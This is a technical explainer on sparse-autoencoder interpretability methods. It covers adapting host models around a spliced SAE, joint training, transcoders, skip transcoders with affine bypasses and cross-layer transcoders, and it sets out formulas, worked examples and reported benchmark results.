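But adapters in the earlier layers can also lower the loss by making the dictionary less sparse. Karvonen warns that this can happen with any SAE that doesn't use TopK. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 1 and its value before thresholding is 0.9. If the host makes its activations 20% larger, that value rises to 1.08 and the latent becomes active. The KL divergence may fall because the reconstruction now uses more latents, and the objective doesn't penalize the rise in L0.

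Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, so the safe choice is to adapt only the layers after the SAE. Those adapters can't affect which latents are active. Anyone who also adapts earlier layers should measure L0 again, since it may have changed.

Which layers are adapted also affects how much compute training takes. If all the adapters come after the SAE, the original and adapted models are identical up to that point, so the early layers need only one forward pass for both, and the backward pass can stop at the SAE. Adapting every layer requires two complete forward passes and a backward pass through the SAE.

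### Several SAEs at once

The method also works with several SAEs at once. The researcher splices them all in and trains one set of adapters on the same output loss. This helps because errors from separate SAEs compound, and adapters between two SAEs can bring the stream closer to the clean activations that the second SAE learned to reconstruct.

With more than one SAE, no placement of the adapters leaves all the latents' activations unchanged. Adapters after the first SAE come before the second, so they can change what the second SAE's latents respond to. If the second SAE uses JumpReLU, they can also raise its L0. A low loss with ten SAEs in place is therefore weaker evidence about the original model than a low loss with one, because the adapters had more opportunities to change how the host works.

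### What happens to the host's general ability

Adapters trained with the SAE in place correct errors that disappear when the SAE is removed. In the earlier example, $W'$ compensates for the SAE shortening the component along $d$, so applying $W'$ to the original activation overshoots by 25% in that direction.

Chen and colleagues measured this side effect by testing adapted models without the SAE. The clearest drop was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where Gemma-2-9B's score fell from 70.0% to 68.8%. The drop is small, but it shows that the adapted host isn't interchangeable with the original. Switching the adapters off restores the original behavior, since the old weights are still there.

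With the SAE in place, the method improved downstream metrics as well as the loss. If there is only one SAE and all the adapters come after it, the same text still activates the same latents by the same amount. Sparse probing and automated explanation scores depend on when latents activate, so they can't change. Only results on tests that run the later layers, such as steering, can improve.

### Which model do the latents describe?

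The main objection to adapting the host is that researchers usually want to understand a model that people already use. Karvonen writes that the unmodified model is preferable for many interpretability workflows, so fine-tuning the SAE suits them better. If a company deploys the original weights, an explanation of the adapted weights might omit the behavior that causes trouble.

Chen and colleagues think interpretability can be improved by changing the model itself as well as by training better SAEs. In their summary for general readers, they describe the aim as training the model to use the interpretable concepts more faithfully, and they say the method gives more confidence about ["what this modified model is doing"]. This is a reasonable goal, but the objection still applies because the extra confidence is about the modified model.

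How much the change matters again depends on where the adapters are. If they all come after a single SAE, descriptions of what activates each latent remain as accurate for the original host as before. Claims about what a latent causes are less likely to hold for the original host, because the adapted layers may respond to the latent differently. A researcher who finds that a latent makes the adapted model more likely to refuse should repeat the experiment with the original weights.

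If there are adapters on both sides of the SAE, the latents can change their meaning entirely. Return to the two-direction example, and let $u$ and $v$ be unit vectors. Suppose an earlier matrix $M$ writes both components to the stream, and a later matrix $W$ reads only $v$. Now make two changes, each of rank 1:

$$M' = M + u\,(v - u)^{T}M, \qquad W' = W + (Wv)\,u^{T}.$$

The first change replaces the component along $u$ with a copy of the component along $v$. The frozen SAE still keeps whatever lies along $u$, so it passes this copy on. The second change makes the later matrix use the copy in place of the original component along $v$. Together, the changes remove the entire added loss of $\ln 2$, and L0 can stay the same. But a description of the latent based on the old $u$ is now wrong, because the latent's activation follows $v$.

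This constructed case shows that a low KL divergence can't rule out an adapter passing hidden information in this way, though it doesn't show that real adapters do so. A direct check is to run the same texts through the original and adapted hosts and compare each latent's activations.

It also helps to report the KL divergence from the original model under three conditions:

| Host | SAE | What the divergence measures |
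|---|---|---|
| Original | Spliced in | The gap before adaptation |
| Adapted | Spliced in | The gap that remains |
| Adapted | Removed | How far the host's own behavior has moved |

A large value in the last row means that the adapters have changed the host's behavior a lot, even if the result in the second row is excellent. A small value suggests that the host's outputs on ordinary text have changed little, but the host may still compute those outputs differently than before.

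### Explaining, replacing and diagnosing

Adapting the host model is hard to recommend to a researcher who wants to explain the original model, because fine-tuning the SAE reduces the loss at least as much and leaves that model unchanged. Adapters after the SAE are a tolerable second choice if the researcher mainly wants to know what information is present at the SAE's layer, but the unadapted SAE already gives the same latent activations.

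The case for fine-tuning the host model is stronger when the adapted model will be used in place of the original, with the SAE left in, because the model being studied is then the one in use. With an SAE in the residual stream, later layers receive only the reconstruction, so all the information they get from that point has passed through the latents, and no error node carries what the SAE missed. The latents may still be hard to understand, and any safety tests done on the original model would need repeating.

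The remaining loss is the main obstacle to this use. The best result on Gemma Scope still left 45% of the gap. Bushnaq and colleagues found that even a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the pretraining compute. Few developers would accept that in a product, though it might be tolerable for a narrow task where inspecting the model matters more than general ability.

Adapters can also help diagnose an SAE's errors, even if the adapted model is never used afterwards. If adapters after the SAE close 40% of the loss gap, at least that share came from information that the reconstruction kept but the original layers couldn't use well. Some of the other 60% may come from missing information, but some may only need a higher adapter rank or longer training. Once neither helps any further, missing information becomes the more likely explanation, and the SAE probably needs more active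 latents or a different training loss. Adapters before the SAE make this test unreliable because they can carry the missing information through by another route.

### Training the host and the dictionary together

Chen and colleagues start with a trained model and a trained SAE. A more ambitious approach is to train the two together from the start, so that each influences the other. In *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, Lai and Heimersheim trained a small character-level GPT-2-style model on Shakespeare. It had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, with SAEs before and after every layer. They added the SAEs' reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties to the model's cross-entropy loss, with a coefficient for each SAE.

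This allows training to reduce the reconstruction error by shrinking all the host's activations, without making the reconstruction more accurate relative to their size. Lai and Heimersheim therefore divided each reconstruction loss by the length of the activations. If that loss is a squared error, as is usual, the division only partly corrects the problem. Halving every activation cuts the squared error to a quarter and the length to a half, so the ratio still falls by half.

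To test whether the model itself had become easier to reconstruct, they discarded the SAEs from training and trained new ones on ten pairs of models. One model in each pair had been trained with the extra terms and the other without. At an L0 of about 50, the new SAEs added less loss to the models trained with the extra terms, though at the third layer they sometimes added more. Splicing in SAEs at every layer at once also added less loss to these models overall.

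A reader asked whether Lai and Heimersheim had discarded the original SAEs because latents that develop alongside a model might seem more interpretable than they are. Lai answered that the original SAEs were quite good, and that he trained new ones to show that the host's weights had changed. The new SAEs are a sensible control, but they don't fully address the concern about interpretability. Fine-tuning could make the host easier to reconstruct by merging several concepts into one direction, which would improve both L0 and loss but make the latents harder to understand. Lai and Heimersheim acknowledge this possibility and say they saw no sign of it.

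In this experiment, the host's cross-entropy was slightly lower than the ordinary model's, probably because the extra terms reduced overfitting to a small dataset that both models saw many times. Large language models see far more varied text, so they may not get this benefit. Lai and Heimersheim also found that overly large coefficients made the host worse. They expect a useful middle range but didn't determine where it lies. Lai later called Chen and colleagues' method more practical, but noted that it still freezes one side, so latents and weights can't adapt to each other.

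Some newer work gives the host model interpretable parts during pretraining, at much larger scale. In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Lanchantin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict concepts taken from an existing SAE and mix them into its hidden state. The model keeps its ordinary token representations alongside the concepts, so it doesn't have to pass everything through the dictionary. It can therefore learn to use the concepts without its activations becoming any easier to reconstruct from them.

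Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) challenges the assumption that making a model interpretable must make it less capable. The company trained models over a thousandfold range of compute and reports that both capability and interpretability improved with scale. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that interpretable models are as capable as ordinary ones, because they could improve steadily with scale and still be worse at every level of compute. Showing that would require comparing the two kinds of model trained with the same compute on the same data.

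A stricter approach is to make most of the weights zero, so that each part of the model connects to only a few others. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that this is a straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions but makes models very expensive to train.

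## Training transcoders, with and without an affine bypass

An SAE is trained to rebuild an activation from itself, and fine-tuning the SAE or the host model doesn't change that task. A transcoder is instead trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, which lets researchers connect latents in different layers using only the weights. Splicing in a plain transcoder sometimes harms the host's predictions more than splicing in an SAE trained on the same layer's output. Adding an affine map that bypasses the latents largely fixes this, but the latents don't describe the computation that passes through the map.

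### The formula and the loss

Dunefsky and colleagues define the transcoder as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

where $x$ is the input to the MLP layer. They train it to minimize

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

Apart from its target, this transcoder is an ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. Like the MLP layer it replaces, it consists of one matrix, a simple nonlinearity and a second matrix, but it is much wider and sparser. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, many of them active at once. Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder for it has 24,576 latents, of which only a small fraction are active on any token.

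An SAE on the MLP's output only compresses what the MLP has already computed, so the MLP still has to run. A transcoder also has to reproduce the MLP's computation, so if the two add the same loss at the same L0, the transcoder has explained more of the model.

This is local training. Researchers can also train transcoders on KL divergence, which matters most when they replace every MLP layer at once.

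### Linking latents through the weights

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE latent for Polish surnames before an MLP layer and wants to know how it affects an SAE latent after the layer. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, and its strength depends on how active each neuron is on a given text. The researcher can measure the effect on one text, but the result may not hold for another. The researcher also can't tell from that measurement whether English surnames would have had the same effect.

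Transcoders avoid this problem because their latents replace the neurons. Take latent $j$ in a later layer, with encoder direction $e_j$. Before the ReLU, its value is $e_j \cdot x + b_j$. The residual stream adds up everything that earlier layers wrote, so $x$ contains a term $z_i\,d_i$ from each latent $i$ of each earlier transcoder, where $d_i$ is that latent's decoder direction. Latent $i$ therefore contributes

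$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the text}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed after training}}.$$

If $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.5$ and latent $i$ has an activation of 4, it adds 2 to latent $j$'s input. When latent $i$ is inactive, it adds nothing, but the dot product is still 0.5 because it depends only on the weights. Without running the model, a researcher can therefore sort all earlier latents by their dot product with $e_j$ to see which ones could activate latent $j$.

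Multiplying $e_j$ by the host's token embeddings also shows which tokens directly increase the latent's activation. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably responds to Polish and other Eastern European surnames. Tracing an effect through an attention head requires multiplying by the head's fixed output matrix and by the attention score between the two tokens, which varies with the text.

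Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They called their modules skip SAEs, which are different from the skip transcoders described below.

The formula applies only when latent $j$ is active, because the ReLU otherwise sets it to zero whatever the contributions are. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that with TopK, the latent also has to be among the $k$ selected for that input. Dunefsky and colleagues also treat the normalization before each layer as multiplication by a constant, hold attention scores at their observed values, and assume that the transcoder approximates the MLP well.

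A large link may also be irrelevant if the two latents are never active on the same text. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes this kind of interference as a major limitation of reading links from weights alone. Ameisen and colleagues address it by reweighting the links by how often the latents are active together, but this requires running the model on data again.

### Two tests of the links

To test whether the links are informative, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random latents in GPT-2 small and tried to work out what they represent without reading any text that activated them. One latent had links from earlier latents for semicolons, years, surnames and opening parentheses. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the texts that activated it most included such citations. This is good evidence that the links can lead to a correct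 explanation, though a handful of case studies can't show how often they do.

They also studied prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year. In the eleventh-layer transcoder, they kept only the latents that varied most across prompts and set the others to zero, then did the same with the MLP's neurons. With fewer than 24 units kept, the latents preserved the behavior better than the neurons. Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply, because that latent raised the probability of all two-digit years equally. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original model on this task.

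### Transcoders and SAEs on three models

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Each dictionary had 32 latents per dimension of the residual stream and trained on 60 million tokens of web text. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output, so both kinds of dictionary replaced the same vector.

On 3.2 million test tokens, the transcoders added no more loss than the SAEs at the same L0, and their advantage seemed to grow in the larger models. However, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

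For the interpretability test they took 50 random latents from each of two dictionaries at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. The dictionaries were closely matched, with an L0 of 44 for the transcoder and 48 for the SAE, and spliced losses of 3.35 and 3.36. A rater looked at the texts that activated each latent most strongly, without knowing which dictionary it came from:

| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
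| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, but only responds to a particular token | 6 | 16 |

The last row is a subset of the first. With only 50 latents each, the transcoder and the SAE show no real difference in the first three rows. The difference in the last row is larger and favors the transcoder, because a latent that merely detects one token is easy to interpret but doesn't reveal much about the model. Without such latents, the transcoder has 35 interpretable latents and the SAE has 22. This result comes from one layer of one model.

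The SAE in this test reconstructed the MLP's input, unlike the SAEs in the loss comparison. The rater saw only when latents activate, which depends on the encoder, so Dunefsky and colleagues chose an SAE whose encoder reads the same input as a transcoder's.

### Adding an affine bypass

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a second path from input to output:

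$$f(x) = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + W_{skip}\,x + b_{dec}.$$

$W_{skip}$ is a full matrix that applies to every token. With the constant $b_{dec}$, it forms an affine map that bypasses the latents. This bypass is small compared with the rest of the dictionary. For a transcoder with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the bypass has 5.3 million weights, while the encoder and decoder together have about 604 million.

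$W_{dec}$ and $W_{skip}$ start at zero, and $b_{dec}$ starts at the mean of the MLP's output, so the transcoder initially predicts this mean for every input and has an FVU of 1. The first update changes $W_{dec}$, $W_{skip}$ and $b_{dec}$ but not the encoder, because the encoder can't affect the output while $W_{dec}$ is zero.

Paulo and colleagues' argument for the bypass is about rank. On all inputs that activate the same set of latents, the part of the output that depends on the input is the linear map

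$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{active}} d_i\, e_i^{T}.$$

With 32 active latents, the transcoder's linear map has rank at most 32, so it can respond to at most 32 independent input directions. A ReLU MLP is also linear within each region where the same neurons are active, but its rank there is relatively high. A sparse sum can therefore only roughly approximate a dense linear map.

### A linear map with one thresholded feature

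An invented MLP layer shows how large the effect can be. Its input has 768 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1. It computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = Mx + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - 2)\,w,$$

where $M$ is a rotation and $u$ and $w$ are unit vectors. The second term is a single thresholded feature, which is active on about 2.3% of tokens.

A ReLU latent can only represent positive values, so the simplest way to pass on one coordinate is with two latents, one for each sign. Here is what an exact reconstruction requires:

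| | Latents in the dictionary | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| Without a bypass | 1,537 | 768, or 769 with the feature |
| With a bypass | 1 | 0, or 1 with the feature |

If the inputs are bounded, a different design could reduce the latents in the first row to one per coordinate by using a large bias to keep each latent always active. But by the rank argument, any design needs at least 768 active latents.

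A TopK transcoder with 32 active latents can't come close to this. If it uses the same paired latents and keeps the 32 largest, it captures about a quarter of the variance of $Mx$. The thresholded feature, the only nonlinear part of the layer, is dropped whenever 32 of the paired latents are larger.

The result depends on the input being dense, though. If $x$ is instead a sum of 50 features with directions $g_i$ and strengths $a_i$, then

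$$Mx = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_i\, M g_i,$$

and 50 latents can represent this exactly, provided each can detect its own feature without interference from the others. Each reads one feature and writes its rotated version. Paulo and colleagues regard this as redundant work, and they believe the bypass lets the latents concentrate on features that matter more.

Some of these latents could be worth having. Suppose $M$ maps the direction for France to the direction for the French language. A plain transcoder would need a latent for this, which a researcher could find. A skip transcoder can do it in $W_{skip}$ without any latent, so the step wouldn't appear in a list of active latents.

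### Results by model

Paulo and colleagues trained each TopK dictionary on 8 billion tokens. The SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output. The detection scores are automated explanation scores for about 500 latents from each dictionary. The table gives rises in loss as percentages of the original loss.

| Host model | Active latents | Rise in loss: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder | Detection: SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
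|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% | 72.7 | – | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% | 71.7 | – | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% | 75.8 | – | 79.6 |

Skip transcoders added less loss than SAEs and had better descriptions on every model. A related test called fuzzing, which checks whether the description picks out the right tokens within a text, gave the same ranking.

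The plain transcoders did less well. Both added more loss than the corresponding SAE, which is not what Dunefsky and colleagues' results would suggest. The plain transcoder with 64 active latents also did worse than the one with 32, even though more active latents should help. That run may have gone wrong, but plain transcoders also explained 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points less variance than SAEs at layers 2 to 10 of Pythia-160M, so the problem isn't limited to one run. The two papers used different activation functions and very different amounts of data, and Dunefsky and colleagues' learning rate favored transcoders. It is unclear whether a plain transcoder can match a well-tuned SAE on loss.

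Even a small percentage increase in loss can be serious. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) spliced a skip transcoder with 32 active latents into one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. This raised the loss to roughly that of a checkpoint a quarter of the way through training. The estimate is rough because the checkpoints' loss on the test prompts didn't fall steadily during training.

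### Where transcoders do worse

Paulo and colleagues also ran three SAEBench evaluations at several layers of each host:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, SAE | 76% to 99% | 58% to 93% | 17% to 22% |
| Variance explained, skip transcoder | 85% to 99.9% | 76% to 94% | 67% to 82% |
| Rise in loss, SAE | 0.2% to 1.4% | 1.5% to 2.0% | 1.1% to 2.1% |
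| Rise in loss, skip transcoder | 0.0% to 1.3% | 1.0% to 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Layers where the skip transcoder has less feature absorption | 2 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 4 |

The skip transcoders explained more variance at every layer, but the Gemma SAEs are a suspiciously weak baseline because they leave about 80% of the variance of their own input unexplained. Either these SAEs trained badly or Gemma's MLP outputs are very hard to describe with few latents, so we may learn little about SAEs in general from the comparison.

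On sparse probing, the skip transcoder scored higher than the SAE at five of the six Pythia layers, and the results on Llama were mixed. On Gemma it scored lower than the SAE at layers 10, 14 and 18, by 0.9, 4.0 and 3.7 points. The last two differences exceed the 3.5-point threshold from Chanin's audit for the noisier version of this task. Paulo and colleagues find it surprising that transcoders are competitive on sparse probing, since transcoders aren't trained to preserve everything in the activation.

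Feature absorption, where general latents fail to activate on some inputs they should cover, was worse for the skip transcoder than for the SAE at 11 of the 18 layers. Paulo and colleagues call the two methods similar and the results noisy, which is fair for most layers, where the error bars are around 20 points. It is harder to accept for layer 14 of Llama, where the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. Paulo and colleagues note that changing the target doesn't fix inefficiencies in how dictionaries learn, and suggest combining transcoders with SAE designs that reduce absorption.

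The benchmarks for unlearning and concept removal couldn't be run on the transcoders, because they need latents that contain all the information in the residual stream. Adding the identity matrix to $W_{skip}$ lets a skip transcoder predict the residual stream after the MLP layer, since it then outputs the layer's input plus its original prediction. But the extra information passes through the bypass, so the latents are no more complete than before.

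### What "no loss of interpretability" means

Paulo and colleagues claim that the bypass doesn't reduce interpretability, meaning that the latents of skip transcoders score at least as high as those of plain transcoders. They compare the two only on Pythia-160M, where the scores clearly support this claim. The scores don't cover the bypass itself, which has no latents to describe.

A skip transcoder could therefore get a perfect interpretability score while its latents explain almost nothing. In the invented layer above, an affine map alone explains more than 99.9% of the variance. If the one remaining latent had an excellent description, the average interpretability score would also be excellent.

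Another possible explanation for the large advantage over SAEs is that latents that read the MLP's input are easier to describe, whatever the dictionary predicts. Paulo and colleagues' transcoders read the MLP's input, while their SAEs read its output. Dunefsky and colleagues compared a transcoder with an SAE that also read the input, and found nearly the same interpretability ratings for both. This explanation is only a guess, because the two papers measured interpretability differently. Running Paulo and colleagues' automated test on an SAE that reads MLP inputs would help check it.

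### How attribution passes through the bypass

Because the bypass is linear, effects can still be traced through the weights. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), each edge of an attribution graph is the product of the source latent's decoder direction, the target's encoder direction and a matrix representing everything between them, with attention and normalization fixed at their values for the prompt. A bypass adds terms to this matrix.

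Leave out attention and normalization, and let $A_m$ be the bypass matrix at layer $m$. The contribution of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ to latent $j$ at layer $\ell'$ becomes

$$z_i \; e_j^{T}\,(I + A_{\ell'-1}) \cdots (I + A_{\ell+1})\; d_i.$$

Without bypasses, every $A_m$ is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. The bypass matrices don't depend on the text, so the contribution still splits into an activation and a fixed link.

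But the link is harder to interpret. Suppose latent $i$ is at layer 3 and latent $j$ at layer 5, with $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.1$. The bypass at layer 4 turns $d_i$ into a vector whose dot product with $e_j$ is 0.4. If latent $i$ has an activation of 4, it contributes 2 to the input of latent $j$, of which 1.6 comes through the bypass. A graph that draws a single edge of strength 2 doesn't show that layer 4 was involved. With ten layers in between, the edge combines the contributions of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ routes, and attention creates many more.

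The bypass is still better than an error node, where tracing has to stop. A researcher can trace an effect back through a bypass to the latents and tokens that caused it, and the bypass matrix is the same for every prompt, so studying it once would help with all of them. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to be good for tracing circuits because these transcoders leave less error, but the researchers didn't test this.

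The replacement score for attribution graphs can overstate the benefit of the bypass. If the bypass is part of the edges, all the influence it carries can count as explained, so the score may rise even if nobody understands what the bypass matrix does.

### How much of the output comes from the bypass

Neither Paulo and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues report what share of the output comes from the bypass. Paulo and colleagues leave analysis of the bypass to future work. They suggest either splitting $W_{skip}$ into its main directions by singular value decomposition and trying to interpret them, or comparing $W_{skip}$ with the best affine approximation of the MLP, which could be learned or derived from the MLP's weights.

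*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) gives formulas for the second approach, assuming normally distributed inputs. In its experiments, quadratic approximations explained well over 95% of the variance in the outputs of MLPs that classify handwritten digits. This result may not carry over to skip transcoders, because language models may be very different and a quadratic approximation is more flexible than the affine map in a skip transcoder.

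The published results give some indirect evidence of how much the bypass contributes to the output. At layers 2 to 10 of Pythia-160M, adding it removed between 24% and 51% of the variance that a plain transcoder left unexplained. Its total share of the output could be much larger than this gain, because it may also compute parts that latents computed in the plain version. The Gemma results hint at this, because 32 active latents explained about a fifth of the variance in the SAE, while the skip transcoder explained around three quarters. The paper doesn't include a plain transcoder for Gemma, which would be needed to test this explanation.

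Paulo and Belrose came close to a direct measurement when they set latents to zero and recorded the loss. But they seem to treat zeroing every latent as equivalent to zeroing the MLP's whole output. With a bypass the two differ, because $W_{skip}\,x$ remains when every latent is zero.

One can test directly how much the latents matter by replacing their contribution with its average, keeping the bypass, and measuring FVU and the spliced loss. If the loss hardly changes, the latents describe little of what the layer does for the output. One can also fit an affine map to the MLP without any latents to see how well it does by itself. A single percentage for the bypass's share of the variance would be misleading, because the bypass and the latents' contribution can be correlated and partly cancel.

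The bypass in a skip transcoder can hide rare nonlinear computations by approximating them with a weak linear effect, so a large share for the bypass wouldn't mean that the MLP is mostly linear. Least squares finds the best affine fit to any function, including a nonlinear one. In the invented layer, if training doesn't give the thresholded feature a latent, the best affine fit includes that feature with a slope of about 0.23 on every token, although the real feature does nothing on nearly 98% of them.

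### Affine terms in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 has per-layer transcoders for every layer of each Gemma 3 model, trained both with and without an affine bypass. The standard versions have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents and a target L0 of 10 or 100. Four layers of each model also have transcoders with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. All of these transcoders use JumpReLU instead of TopK.

McDougall and colleagues credit the bypass to Dunefsky and colleagues, but the formula in that paper has no such term. McDougall and colleagues give two reasons for using it. First, MLP layers seem to behave partly linearly, and a bypass can represent this behavior without using latents. Second, the host model may spread one feature over several layers, with an MLP layer only passing it on in rotated form. They argue that a linear map represents this more faithfully and gives cleaner attributions, since the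 decoder can then mainly represent what is new at that layer. This argument is convincing where the MLP only rotates a feature, but the affine fit looks the same where it doesn't.

Adding an affine bypass lowered FVU at the same L0 for both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. In attribution graphs for Gemma 3 1B on the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", fewer latents accounted for a given share of the total influence when the transcoders had a bypass.

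McDougall and colleagues show both results as curves and don't state how large the gains are. The first result is unsurprising, because the bypass adds parameters that aren't included in L0. The second comes from one prompt. A graph with fewer latents is easier to read, but it can have fewer because the bypass now computes what some of the missing latents used to compute.

The release includes both versions, so users can check this by comparing their graphs. If a concept has its own latent only in the plain transcoder's graph, the bypass may have taken it over in the skip transcoder. Users of a ready-made dictionary should also check which version it is. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, the page for a layer-26 transcoder of Gemma 3 4B shows this only by the word "affine" at the end of a file path.

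## Training cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each latent write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers, whereas a skip transcoder adds an affine bypass. CLTs shorten the paths in attribution graphs and leave less of the influence in error nodes than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) do. However, CLTs have a very large number of parameters, and recent ones for open models still leave about a quarter of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained.

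### The architecture and the loss

A CLT has one encoder for each layer of the host model. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that MLP layer $\ell$ reads and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer. Ameisen and colleagues compute the latents as

$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

and predict each MLP output from the latents of that layer and every earlier one:

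$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, z^{k}.$$

If every decoder with $k < \ell$ is zero, the CLT reduces to a set of PLTs. The separate matrices let a latent write a different direction at each layer, or nothing. In practice, some latents contribute mainly to one or a few layers and others contribute to every layer up to the last, but most fall in between.

Training minimizes the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

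$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert w_i^{\ell} \rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\right).$$

Here $w_i^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the vectors that latent $i$ writes, $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength, and $c$ controls how quickly the penalty levels off. The training is still local, because the encoders read the original model's activations and the targets are the original MLP outputs. But the layers have to train together, since a latent at layer 1 affects the error at every later layer.

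The penalty approximates a count of active latents. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives example settings of $c = 4$ and a $\lambda$ that rises linearly from 0 to 10 during training. With $c = 4$, the penalty is $0.38\lambda$ for a latent whose total output has length 0.1, $0.999\lambda$ for length 1, and almost exactly $\lambda$ for length 2. Shrinking a strong latent therefore barely reduces this penalty, though it would reduce an L1 penalty.

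Writing to more layers also adds little to a latent's penalty. A latent that writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers has a total length of 4, so its penalty is about the same as that of a latent that writes to only one. Sixteen PLT latents that wrote the same vectors would incur 16 times the penalty. The loss therefore favors latents that write to many layers, wherever the host's MLP outputs allow it.

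### Why one latent can replace a chain

Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially across layers. Each layer normalizes the stream before reading it, so a concept written early becomes fainter unless later layers amplify it. PLTs need a separate latent for each amplification, and each of these latents feeds the next.

In an invented example, a token puts 1 unit of a concept's direction into the stream, and each of four MLP layers doubles the amount:

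| MLP layer | Units in the stream before it | Units it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |

The output then receives 16 units. PLTs need four latents for this, one per layer. The one at layer 4 receives 4 units from the latent at layer 3, 2 from layer 2, 1 from layer 1 and 1 directly from the token. Weighted by strength, the average path from the token to the output has 3 edges. A CLT needs only one latent, at layer 1, which writes 1, 2, 4 and 8 units to the four MLP outputs, and the average path has 1.94 edges. With 12 such layers, the PLT average rises to 7, while the CLT average stays just below 2.

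Shorter paths have fewer steps to interpret and fewer places where a missing latent or a large error can break the trace. On the Copenhagen prompt, the average path length was 3.7 with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT.

The shortcut works only if the later MLP outputs depend on what the early latent can already detect. If a later layer responds to information that attention has brought in after that point, the CLT needs a new latent at that layer. If the host does compute its answer through the chain, the CLT graph leaves out real steps, and a low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out.

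Researchers can still read links between latents from the weights. For latent $i$ at layer $\ell$ and latent $j$ at a later layer $\ell'$, the direct contribution through the residual stream, leaving out normalization, is

$$z_i \; e_j \cdot \sum_{k=\ell}^{\ell'-1} d_i^{\,k},$$

where $d_i^{\,k}$ is the direction that latent $i$ writes at layer $k$ and $e_j$ the direction that latent $j$ reads. Anything latent $i$ writes at layer $\ell'$ or above comes too late to affect latent $j$.

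### How well it works on an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their largest CLTs compare as follows:

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Normalized reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
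| L0, all layers together | 88 | 235 |

The commercial model is clearly harder to reconstruct, even with three times as many latents and more of them active.

On 18L, CLTs had lower error at a given sparsity than a set of PLTs with the same total number of latents, and did better on two automated measures of interpretability. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the model's own neurons with activations below a threshold set to zero. Interpretability improved as the CLTs grew, but the larger ones trained for longer, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

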